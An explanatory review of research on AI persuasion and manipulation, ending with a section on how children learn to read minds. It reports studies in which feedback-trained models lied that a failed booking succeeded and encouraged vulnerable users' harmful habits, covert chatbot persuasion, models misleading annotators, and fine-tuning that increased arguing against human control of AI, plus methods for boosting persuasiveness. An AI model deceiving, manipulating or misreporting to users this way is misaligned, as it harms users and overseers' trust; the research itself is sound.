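The number of factual claims a model makes may explain less about how well it persuades people to act than about how well it changes their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

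Getting someone to act may therefore depend on something other than the amount of information. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose and combine techniques during the conversation, such as appealing to emotion or helping the person plan when to act. It beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points, so being able to choose between techniques added little. The effects on behaviour were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting a supporter to act is easier than winning over an opponent, and a model could do it without detecting much about the person.

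In the donation experiment, Claude had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments. It could also write without limits on length or speed. Nobody has tested whether it would still beat canvassers if it had to write short messages slowly, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its success comes from skill.

The people being persuaded rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which seems to suggest that models don't persuade through information alone. But they also rated Claude higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had influenced them, from stirring their emotions to getting them to make a plan. The higher empathy ratings may therefore just reflect a tendency for people who have been persuaded to rate the persuader highly on everything.

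Longer messages may also make models seem more empathetic. When the models arguing about policy had to write short, slow messages, the people they were trying to persuade gave lower ratings for how well their partner understood them (down 6.8 points out of 100) and how much they had learned (down 11.8). Long, prompt replies leave more room to acknowledge what someone has said. Seeming empathetic would help a fraudster whatever the cause, but the ratings are poor evidence that the models could tell what people were feeling.

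### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the persuadees again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy answered. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

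The persuasive effect probably fades over months rather than days. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This suggests that people weren't merely giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

A one-off fraud doesn't need a lasting effect, but a campaign or a long-running fraud would have to keep persuading people. These experiments didn't test whether a model can do that without people tiring of it.

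### Conditions that favoured the models

The models had all been through post-training, so their success can't show what they would have learned from recorded text alone. They also benefited from earlier experiments on people. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight strategies in a project with 76,977 participants and found that telling a model to provide information worked best. In the later contest with human experts, every model arguing about policy was given that instruction.

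This is a kind of practice, except that the researchers did the learning and gave the result to the models in a prompt. It accounts for only part of the effect. In the 2025 experiments, models instructed to provide information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

The setting also helped the AI. The researchers paid the persuadees, who had agreed to spend several minutes discussing a topic someone else had chosen. People outside an experiment can ignore the message. The human persuaders were strangers to the persuadees, so the AI's lead might not hold against a friend or a family doctor. They also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, so their slowness mattered more than it would in some real campaigns.

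Most of this evidence comes from the UK and the US. In experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues compared people's responses in India with those in the UK or the US, and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from one country may therefore not hold in another.

### Open and covert persuasion

In all of these political conversations, the persuader argued openly for a position. An AI company that wanted to shift its users' opinions would more likely do it quietly, in conversations about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this quiet approach with a chatbot they built and 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks.

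For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, for example in a conversation about personal finances. Everyone else used the chatbot without these instructions, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

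Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. The researchers also estimated how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted the estimated vote by 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no effect, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The 21 points are a share of votes, so they are not directly comparable with the 12.9 points in the earlier experiment. A change of 0.49 on a five-point scale is about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Open persuasion was therefore about equally effective in the two studies.

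Covert persuasion did so badly partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested financial topics to users. Even among people who heard the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.09 points on the five-point scale, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't more persuaded.

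The covert arguments were also short. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. If models persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, they have little chance to do so in a passing remark. Even with such short arguments, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to go on using it.

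If manipulation is hidden influence, only the covert chatbot was manipulating people. Success at open persuasion is therefore weak evidence of skill at manipulation. In a separate test, the models behind the covert chatbot, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were very persuasive when they could argue openly about basic income. But the covert and open approaches also differed in length and frequency, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding an aim makes an argument weaker.

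Arguing openly doesn't make persuasion fair either. In the contest with human experts, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Someone persuaded by a long list of claims, some of them false, knows that the other side is arguing a case but can't judge the argument properly.

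Covert influence can work well when people have already asked for advice on the decision. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored".

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
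|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and conceal this | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Concealment roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search page, but the remaining 18 points still far exceeded the 1 point that covert persuasion achieved in the experiment on basic income. The researchers had chosen the books at random, so the chatbot had to argue for whatever it was given, which takes some ability to connect a product with what a person says they want. But the stakes were low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to $1 in cash, and people may be easy to persuade when they don't much care what they choose.

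### Personalisation

The best evidence is that information about the person being persuaded helps a model very little, at least in political arguments, which suggests that models don't persuade people by understanding them as individuals. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and trained others with details such as age, gender and party as well. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

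Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that political messages tailored to the reader were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports the best-known result on the other side, from online debates in which GPT-4 had personal data about the other person. It did better than human opponents in 64.4% of the debates with a clear result. But that figure compares an AI with people, so on its own it doesn't show how much the personal data added.

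Tailoring a message can also make it less persuasive if the persuader misjudges the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of messages asking for donations to charity. Messages tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Knowing someone for longer might matter more than having a list of facts about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or had the person's answers to a long survey. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its bad suggestions. After the first session, they were less inclined to follow advice from the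 personalised versions than from the ordinary one. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

These weak results may mean that models are bad at using personal information, or that there is little to gain from it. In the earlier example of stories and facts, facts worked better on both sympathetic and hostile listeners, so a persuader who knew which kind of listener they had would have no reason to change approach. If most people respond to roughly the same arguments about a policy, even a perfect judge of character would have only a small advantage. Also, a model without a profile still reads what the other person writes, and may learn enough from that to make the profile redundant.

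Information that people don't choose to reveal might be more useful. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that could sometimes use their heart rate and pupil size to adjust its tone. They moved towards its position in 53% of conversations when it had these signals and 26% when it didn't. The study was very small and didn't test whether the chatbot interpreted the signals correctly. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, so it may have been more persuasive simply because it was more assertive.

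## What practice and feedback add to recordings

The practice view holds that even very advanced AI systems will have weak social skills because they get almost no practice interacting with people. Models learn about people from text and from reward models that imitate human preferences. On this view, such material can teach a model what people tend to do, believe or want, but not how a person would react if the model did something different. To supply the missing practice, a developer would have to hire a great many people, which would be very expensive, or use a cheap substitute such as other AI systems, which would probably work poorly.

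The person who put the argument this way in a 2026 online discussion also named two ways it could fail. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or a model might become extremely persuasive without much social skill, for instance because it knows more than the people it talks to. Someone else suggested that AI companies already have the missing data, in conversations in which users state a view, say they are open to changing it, and end by writing that the chatbot has convinced them.

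The second step is too strong, because recordings can include experiments, and networks trained only on recordings have learned to run their own. Practice could still add a lot. Researchers can find out how much by changing one stage of a model's training and measuring the effect on real people.

### Size, post-training and prompts

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are the largest comparison of this kind, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Across all the versions the researchers tested, a conversation moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The table shows how much different changes added.

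| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining, with the same fine-tuning | 1.8 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to provide information, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Choosing open models' replies by their predicted effect | 2.3 |
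| Choosing commercial models' replies by their predicted effect | 0.6 |

To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned open models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no training in persuasion. The models with more pretraining were more persuasive, although pretraining provides no practice on people. Two Llama 3.1 models prepared this way shifted people's views by 7.3 points on average, about as much as the professional canvassers did in the later contest between AI and human experts (6.9 points), though the issues were different.

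This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models without practice will be clumsy persuaders. The test isn't perfectly clean, because a chatbot generated the 100,000 conversations, and some effects of its own feedback training may have carried over. The result also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since more pretraining may have given the larger models either a better understanding of people or just more facts to argue with.

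The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing suggests that the newer version had practised persuading people. Its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's, and the number of claims it made rose more when the researchers told it to provide information, so it may simply have become more likely to make claims.

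Instructing a model to provide information added as much as any training method the researchers tried on open models. Chen and colleagues later used the same instruction with GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, so a model can benefit from practice without having done it itself.

### Learning from recorded results

Fine-tuning a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment barely made it more persuasive. Training a separate model to predict the results of conversations helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues had 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to change someone's opinion, with the person's ratings before and after. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from any point in a conversation, how much the person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn,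 and the system sent the one predicted to persuade the person most.

This raised the open models' effect by about a third. The open models had not practised on anyone and relied on a record of another model's practice. The pattern is the same as in the cooking game and the donation experiment, where agents that learned from results did better than agents that copied successes.

The selected replies contained slightly more information, about 1.15 extra claims per conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest may have come from choosing better arguments or wording for the person, which is closer to social skill. This estimate is rough because the 0.3-point figure is a correlation.

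Commercial models gained much less, and in one of two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may be too similar for choosing among them to matter much. With the same help, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but it needed a copy of GPT-4o to choose its replies, so the whole system was not small.

Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect also reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

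*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in advertising rather than in a survey. Meta built a language model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite advertisers' texts. Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture and audience, which removes many of the usual confounders. Meta used these records to train a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks, then used its scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

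For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate well-written advertisements. Advertisers with the first model got 6.7% more clicks per view. If 300 of every 10,000 views led to a click with the imitation model, about 320 would with the first. Some of the gain may have come from these advertisers creating 18.5% more versions of their texts, which gave Meta's system more to choose from, since it favours the versions that do best. The experiment also measured only clicks, and getting someone to click is a much smaller step than changing their mind.

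In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Imitation helped, and recorded outcomes added nothing. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues and rate their agreement before and after each one. Successive versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote most of the texts. One training stage fine-tuned the model on a public collection of persuasive arguments. The next stage used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed readers' ratings more.

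Fine-tuning on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. This means the average reader of the fine-tuned model's texts would change their attitude more than about 62% of people who read the earlier version's texts would. The stage that used recorded outcomes added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

This result is weak evidence for several reasons. The model was small, and the collection has only about 1,300 arguments, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 56,000 conversations. Both stages used the same arguments, so the model had little new to learn in the second. The earlier version had not been trained to argue for a given claim, and may have improved mainly by learning what the task was. Texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, although a single message from the similar GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by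 6.1 points in the larger study, so the texts or the measurement may have hidden real differences.

Together, the experiments suggest that training on enough records of what worked can make a model more persuasive, even if the model didn't make the attempts itself.

### The price of practice

The third step of the argument, which is about cost, looks weak for short conversations. In experiments for *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers paid human persuaders a bonus of $1 for every 20 percentage points they moved someone, up to $5. A developer training an AI system would have to pay only the people being persuaded. Even at $5 per conversation, 56,283 conversations would cost about $280,000, which is little for a large AI company.

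Chat logs could be an even cheaper source of data. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 ends with the user conceding a point. The company would collect 1,000 of these a day and have more than 56,283 within two months. It would also have the conversations in which users did not concede.

The effect of a reply is also easier to measure from a text chatbot's logs than from transcripts of human sellers. A chatbot's reply depends only on text that the company can record, so no unrecorded smile or frown can confound the comparison. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so similar users get different replies and the company can compare the results. The company could also randomly assign users to different versions of the model.

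Chat logs record outcomes as unreliably as other transcripts do. Someone who leaves without a word may have changed their mind or left for an unrelated reason. People who say they are open to persuasion are probably easier to persuade than most. A company could address some of these problems by asking users for their opinions before and after a conversation, as researchers do.

The argument about cost is much stronger for influence that takes a long time. A ten-minute conversation gives a result in ten minutes, but a fraud that depends on three months of friendship gives one result per victim every three months. Few people would volunteer for such a fraud, and nobody could run one ethically. If learning this kind of manipulation requires practice, a developer can't easily buy that practice.

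### Practising on other models

Conversations between models cost almost nothing to run, and Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used them to let a model practise persuasion. One model argued for a claim drawn from four collections of human arguments, including ChangeMyView. Another played the listener and chose one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support. The persuader's reward was the change in the listener's position from its starting point.

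They trained a model with 3 billion parameters against one listener, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested it on two others. The table shows how far it moved each listener on a scale from 1 to 7 over three rounds.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The model also improved with listeners it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But nobody tested whether it had become better at persuading people. The 45 people in the study only read transcripts and judged whether the listener's reactions were reasonable. The persuader in those transcripts was a different model, DeepSeek-R1.

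Scores also depend heavily on which model stands in for a person. Before any training, the persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama. General ability seems to have mattered more than practice in this setting. DeepSeek-R1, which had no training on the task, moved Llama by 1.27 points, over three times as far as the small model did after practising.

Models may also have weaknesses that people don't share. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to convince other models of false claims, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). They tried 11 psychological strategies and found that the best one depended on the model and the subject. When GPT-4o tried to persuade a copy of itself, posing as an authority worked for the claim about Roth, but giving many arguments did not. The reverse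 was true for a claim about the official language of a British art society. The researchers then trained three models to prefer the replies that had worked, which made them more successful. Because all the listeners were models, the three trained models may have learned little about people.

More realistic simulated listeners may be possible. According to *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), people resist persuasion for different reasons, such as an entrenched belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of being pushed or real ambivalence, and most simulations ignore these differences. The researchers simulated a listener with such reasons and rewarded the persuader after every turn for changes in the listener's beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instead describes training the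 listener, which earns a reward for changing its beliefs as a mathematical model of human judgement predicts, for example by giving too much or too little weight to new evidence. The listener's realism is therefore limited by the accuracy of that model.

The reward models in the political and advertising experiments are stand-ins too, since they predict how people would react. Unlike the simulated listeners, they were trained on real people's measured reactions, and the improvements they produced mostly carried over to real people. So the claim that stand-ins will be poor is doubtful where a developer can measure enough human reactions, though it may well be true of chatbots playing a part.

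### Training on approval

Companies can also train models on whether users like their replies, which users indicate for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what behavior such training might produce. For ethical and practical reasons, it uses other models to simulate the users.

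The experiments started with Llama 3 8B, which had been through safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, the users rated its replies, and training made well-rated replies more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users' destructive habits because they rated those replies highly.

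When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to give it to them and behave properly with nearly everyone else. It had to work out from a user's background what that user would reward, which is part of the skill of manipulation. However, another model had written those backgrounds to make some users seem gullible or dependent and others independent, and real people's vulnerabilities are harder to see. The effect persisted, though, when the backgrounds no longer described users as gullible.

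Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When the researchers removed conversations that a second model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

These experiments are better evidence of what feedback inclines a model to do than of its skill with people, because the simulated users were set up to reward bad behaviour. The conversations also involved only one or two exchanges. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to make the manipulation noticeably worse, so the study provides no evidence that feedback can teach a model to influence someone gradually.

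Some evidence from real people shows a similar but milder effect. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. But the finding that a model learns to single out a vulnerable minority still rests on simulated users.

### From harmless topics to harmful ones

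A developer might train a model to persuade people only for good purposes, but the model can start persuading people in other situations too. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the same collection of arguments that Dalmiere and colleagues used. The topics were harmless, and the researchers removed the 280 arguments that were deliberately deceptive. They then had simulated users express doubt about a claim, and counted how often the model argued for the claim without being told to.

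| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model usually gave a balanced answer. Afterwards, it tended to take a side, even when a user had just objected to something terrible. The arguments it was trained on all took a side, so it may have learned to argue for whatever claim came up rather than acquired a harmful aim. The count may be too low, because it excludes cases in which the model argued against the claim.

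Chang and colleagues tested one small model on one dataset, used another model to judge what counted as an attempt to persuade, and didn't measure whether the attempts would have worked on anyone. But the fine-tuning consisted entirely of imitating recorded arguments, with no rewards and no listeners. A model can therefore become more likely to try to persuade people without practising on them.

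## How people come by social ability

The evolutionary view, that machines lack social faculties people inherit, depends on people inheriting such faculties. Evolution clearly contributed something, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn to negotiate as the children do. But developmental psychologists disagree about how much of their social ability children inherit and how much they learn from other people. Most of the psychologists' evidence is about theory of mind, which many of them call mindreading, and much of it comes from false-belief tasks.

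### Four accounts of mindreading

Children usually begin to pass false-belief tasks at about age four. Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen explained this by proposing that people inherit a module, a mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. On this account, children don't have to work out that other people have beliefs. A three-year-old who fails the task may know what the character believes but be unable to resist naming the object's real location.

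Others think that children build a theory of how minds work much as a scientist would, by guessing why people do things and revising their guesses when someone does something unexpected. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* groups this idea with the innate module, because in both cases people rely on implicit knowledge about minds. It contrasts the two with the simulation account, in which people imagine being in someone else's position and expect that person to react as they would.

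In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Adults talk to children about what people want, think and have misunderstood, and the children gradually learn to describe minds in the same ways. Heyes accepts that genes matter, but thinks they mainly made humans friendlier than their primate ancestors, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning in general.

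| Account | Who should understand false beliefs |
|---|---|
| Innate module | Nearly everyone, perhaps including infants and people with little language, unless the module is damaged |
| Theory built by the child | People who have observed a lot of behaviour, whether or not anyone discussed it with them |
| Simulation | People with enough experience of their own thoughts, especially when the other person resembles them |
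| Cultural teaching | People who have had many conversations about what others think |

Heyes compares mindreading with reading print to argue that specialised brain regions and heritable disorders are poor evidence that an ability is innate. Both are familiar arguments for a mindreading module, since particular brain regions respond when people think about minds, and autism, which runs in families, can make mindreading harder. Reading also involves particular brain regions, and dyslexia runs in families, yet writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it. The comparison doesn't show that mindreading is learned.

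In an earlier paper, Heyes and Chris Frith claimed that mindreading varies between cultures as much as reading does. Strickland and Jacob dispute this in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, and *Genetic contribution to 'theory of mind' in adolescence* (2018) notes that theory of mind develops in largely the same way across cultures. According to BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, each side has trouble with what the other explains well. Natural selection does not easily explain why people's judgements vary so much between cultures and are so often wrong, and culture does not easily explain the similarities.

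### Infants' eye movements

If children inherit an understanding of beliefs, they might show it before they can talk about it, for example by where they look. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked ahead of time to where an actor with a false belief would search. Others reported similar results with younger infants and apes. Neither infants nor apes have had conversations about minds, so Heyes acknowledges that her account would be wrong if these looks came from the mechanism adults use to reason about beliefs.

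However, other researchers have struggled to reproduce the 2007 result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it twice, with 48 and then 78 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, worked with two of the original researchers and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They tested 160 children aged about two, and only about half looked to where the actor was going to act, even when predicting this didn't depend on a false belief. The method hardly measured anticipation, so its failure is weak evidence about what two-year-olds understand.

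ManyBabies, a consortium of over 800 researchers who test infants with shared procedures, then designed a new task to test something simpler than understanding of false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports the results, and Zimmer's doctoral thesis gives more detail. Toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and adults watched short films in which one animal chased another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The fleeing animal hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either saw the move or was away while it happened.

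When the chaser entered the tunnel to look for the other animal, the film stopped for four seconds. The researchers measured how long viewers looked at each exit. Viewers who kept track of what the chaser knew should have looked longer at the exit near the hiding place when the chaser had seen the animal hide.

| Viewers | Share of looking at the correct exit if the chaser knew | If the chaser didn't know |
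|---|---|---|
| 703 adults | about 58% | about 38% |
| 521 toddlers | about 56% | about 66% |

Adults did what the researchers expected, and toddlers did the reverse. The toddlers could follow a chase, since they had anticipated the chaser's exit in four warm-up films. But they anticipated it less with each film and may have been losing interest. The chaser was also away for less time in the films where it knew the hiding place. The ManyBabies researchers leave open whether toddlers don't distinguish knowledge from ignorance or the task failed to show that they do.

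Larger samples can't show why an infant looks at something longer. The reason may be surprise, interest, confusion or preference, as McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. In another ManyBabies project, 37 laboratories failed to confirm that infants prefer characters who help others over characters who hinder them.

The evidence that infants are interested in people is stronger. Newborns turn their heads further to follow a face-like pattern than to follow the same pattern upside down. Across 67 laboratories, infants preferred the high-pitched, melodic speech that many adults use with babies over ordinary speech between adults. The preference was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, so experience influences it too.

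### Deaf children and a new language

Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and few of those parents become fluent in a sign language. Their children can see people act on beliefs all day but miss most of what people say about beliefs. If children could build a theory of mind from observed behaviour alone, these children should manage fairly well.

*Emotion recognition and false belief in deaf or hard-of-hearing preschool children* describes an early study in which 65% of deaf children aged 8 to 13 did poorly on a false-belief task. In later studies, deaf children who had signed from birth did about as well as hearing children, which suggests that the other children struggled because they lacked early access to language, rather than because they were deaf.

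According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), deaf children with delayed language also did badly on tasks designed to need very few words, which suggests that they had not simply misunderstood the questions. Those with larger vocabularies did better, as did those who understood sentences of the form "Sally thinks that the cookie is in the drawer". In one study that points the other way, described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025), a small group of people who had signed from birth did no better than other deaf young adults on a test of sarcasm, double bluffs and similar problems. The test was probably in writing, which may have hidden a difference.

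Nicaragua provides an unusual test because its sign language is new. Deaf children at an expanded school in Managua began to create it among themselves in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Later arrivals learned it from them and developed it further. The first signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, while the next group had more.

In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. The adults, who had learned an early form of their sign language as children, used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief task that required little language. Signers whose language grew during the study also became better at understanding false beliefs. As Heyes points out, the adults were about ten years older than the adolescents, so they had had an extra decade to observe others and reflect on their own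 thoughts. If either were enough, they should have done better.

Learning to sign late seems to have a lasting effect. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 deaf people on Nicaragua's eastern coast, half of whom had begun learning the language by age ten. In one picture, a boy thinks he has caught a fish, but lifting a flap shows that it is an old boot. Participants had to point to what the boy was thinking about. The early learners did much better on this test, although the late learners were on average ten years older and had been signing for nearly as long.

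The late learners could still think about minds. When Morgan and Kegl also had them retell a cartoon about a man deciding whether to keep money that a rich woman had dropped, they could describe some of his thoughts and temptations. Early language may therefore matter more for reasoning about false beliefs than for understanding what someone wants.

The most extreme cases are deaf adults who have never learned an established language. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four such Nicaraguans, aged 26 to 35. They communicate through their own gestures, which their families only partly share, but they have ordinary social lives and show no sign of social impairment.

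The test used almost no language. Participants chose the best of three plates of cookies, then discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. They earned money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. A similar test used a matchbox that turned out to contain a key.

| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf adults with no established language | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
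| First-generation signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

All four adults without an established language predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with the most real cookies, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. Yet they could tell what someone across a table saw, and they remembered what an outdated photograph showed as well as the other groups did. Remembering an earlier state of the world was not enough for them to reason about beliefs, though the two abilities partly shared a mechanism in the language models that Sahin and colleagues studied.

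Four people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the deaf adults and the Spanish speakers were equally likely to pass, four passes distributed at random among the twelve people would all go to Spanish speakers about one time in seven. It is also surprising that half the Spanish speakers failed the easier test, since they had heard people talk about thoughts all their lives. Gagne and Coppola suggest that a lack of schooling and of contact with unfamiliar people might explain this. Five of the first-generation signers had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and had not improved.

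In 2003, Heidi Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds several kinds of training, some of which used deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. The children's understanding of false beliefs improved when they talked about what the objects seemed to be and what they really were. It also improved when they practiced sentences about what people think or say, but not when they saw the objects without discussing them. Children therefore seem to learn some things from conversation that they don't learn from seeing the events alone.

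### Twins and apes

Twin studies can help explain why some children are better at mindreading than others. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If *r* is the correlation between twins' scores, a simple estimate of the share of differences due to genes is:

$$\text{heritability} = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

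If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the estimated heritability is 20%. This assumes that identical twins' experiences are no more similar than fraternal twins'.

*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* reports estimates of 67% from 119 pairs of three-year-old twins, 15% from 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds, and 12% from over 600 pairs of nine-year-olds. The first figure comes from a small sample, so the apparent fall after age three may not be real. At nine, about two-thirds of the differences came from influences that twins don't share, which can include different friends and errors in the test.

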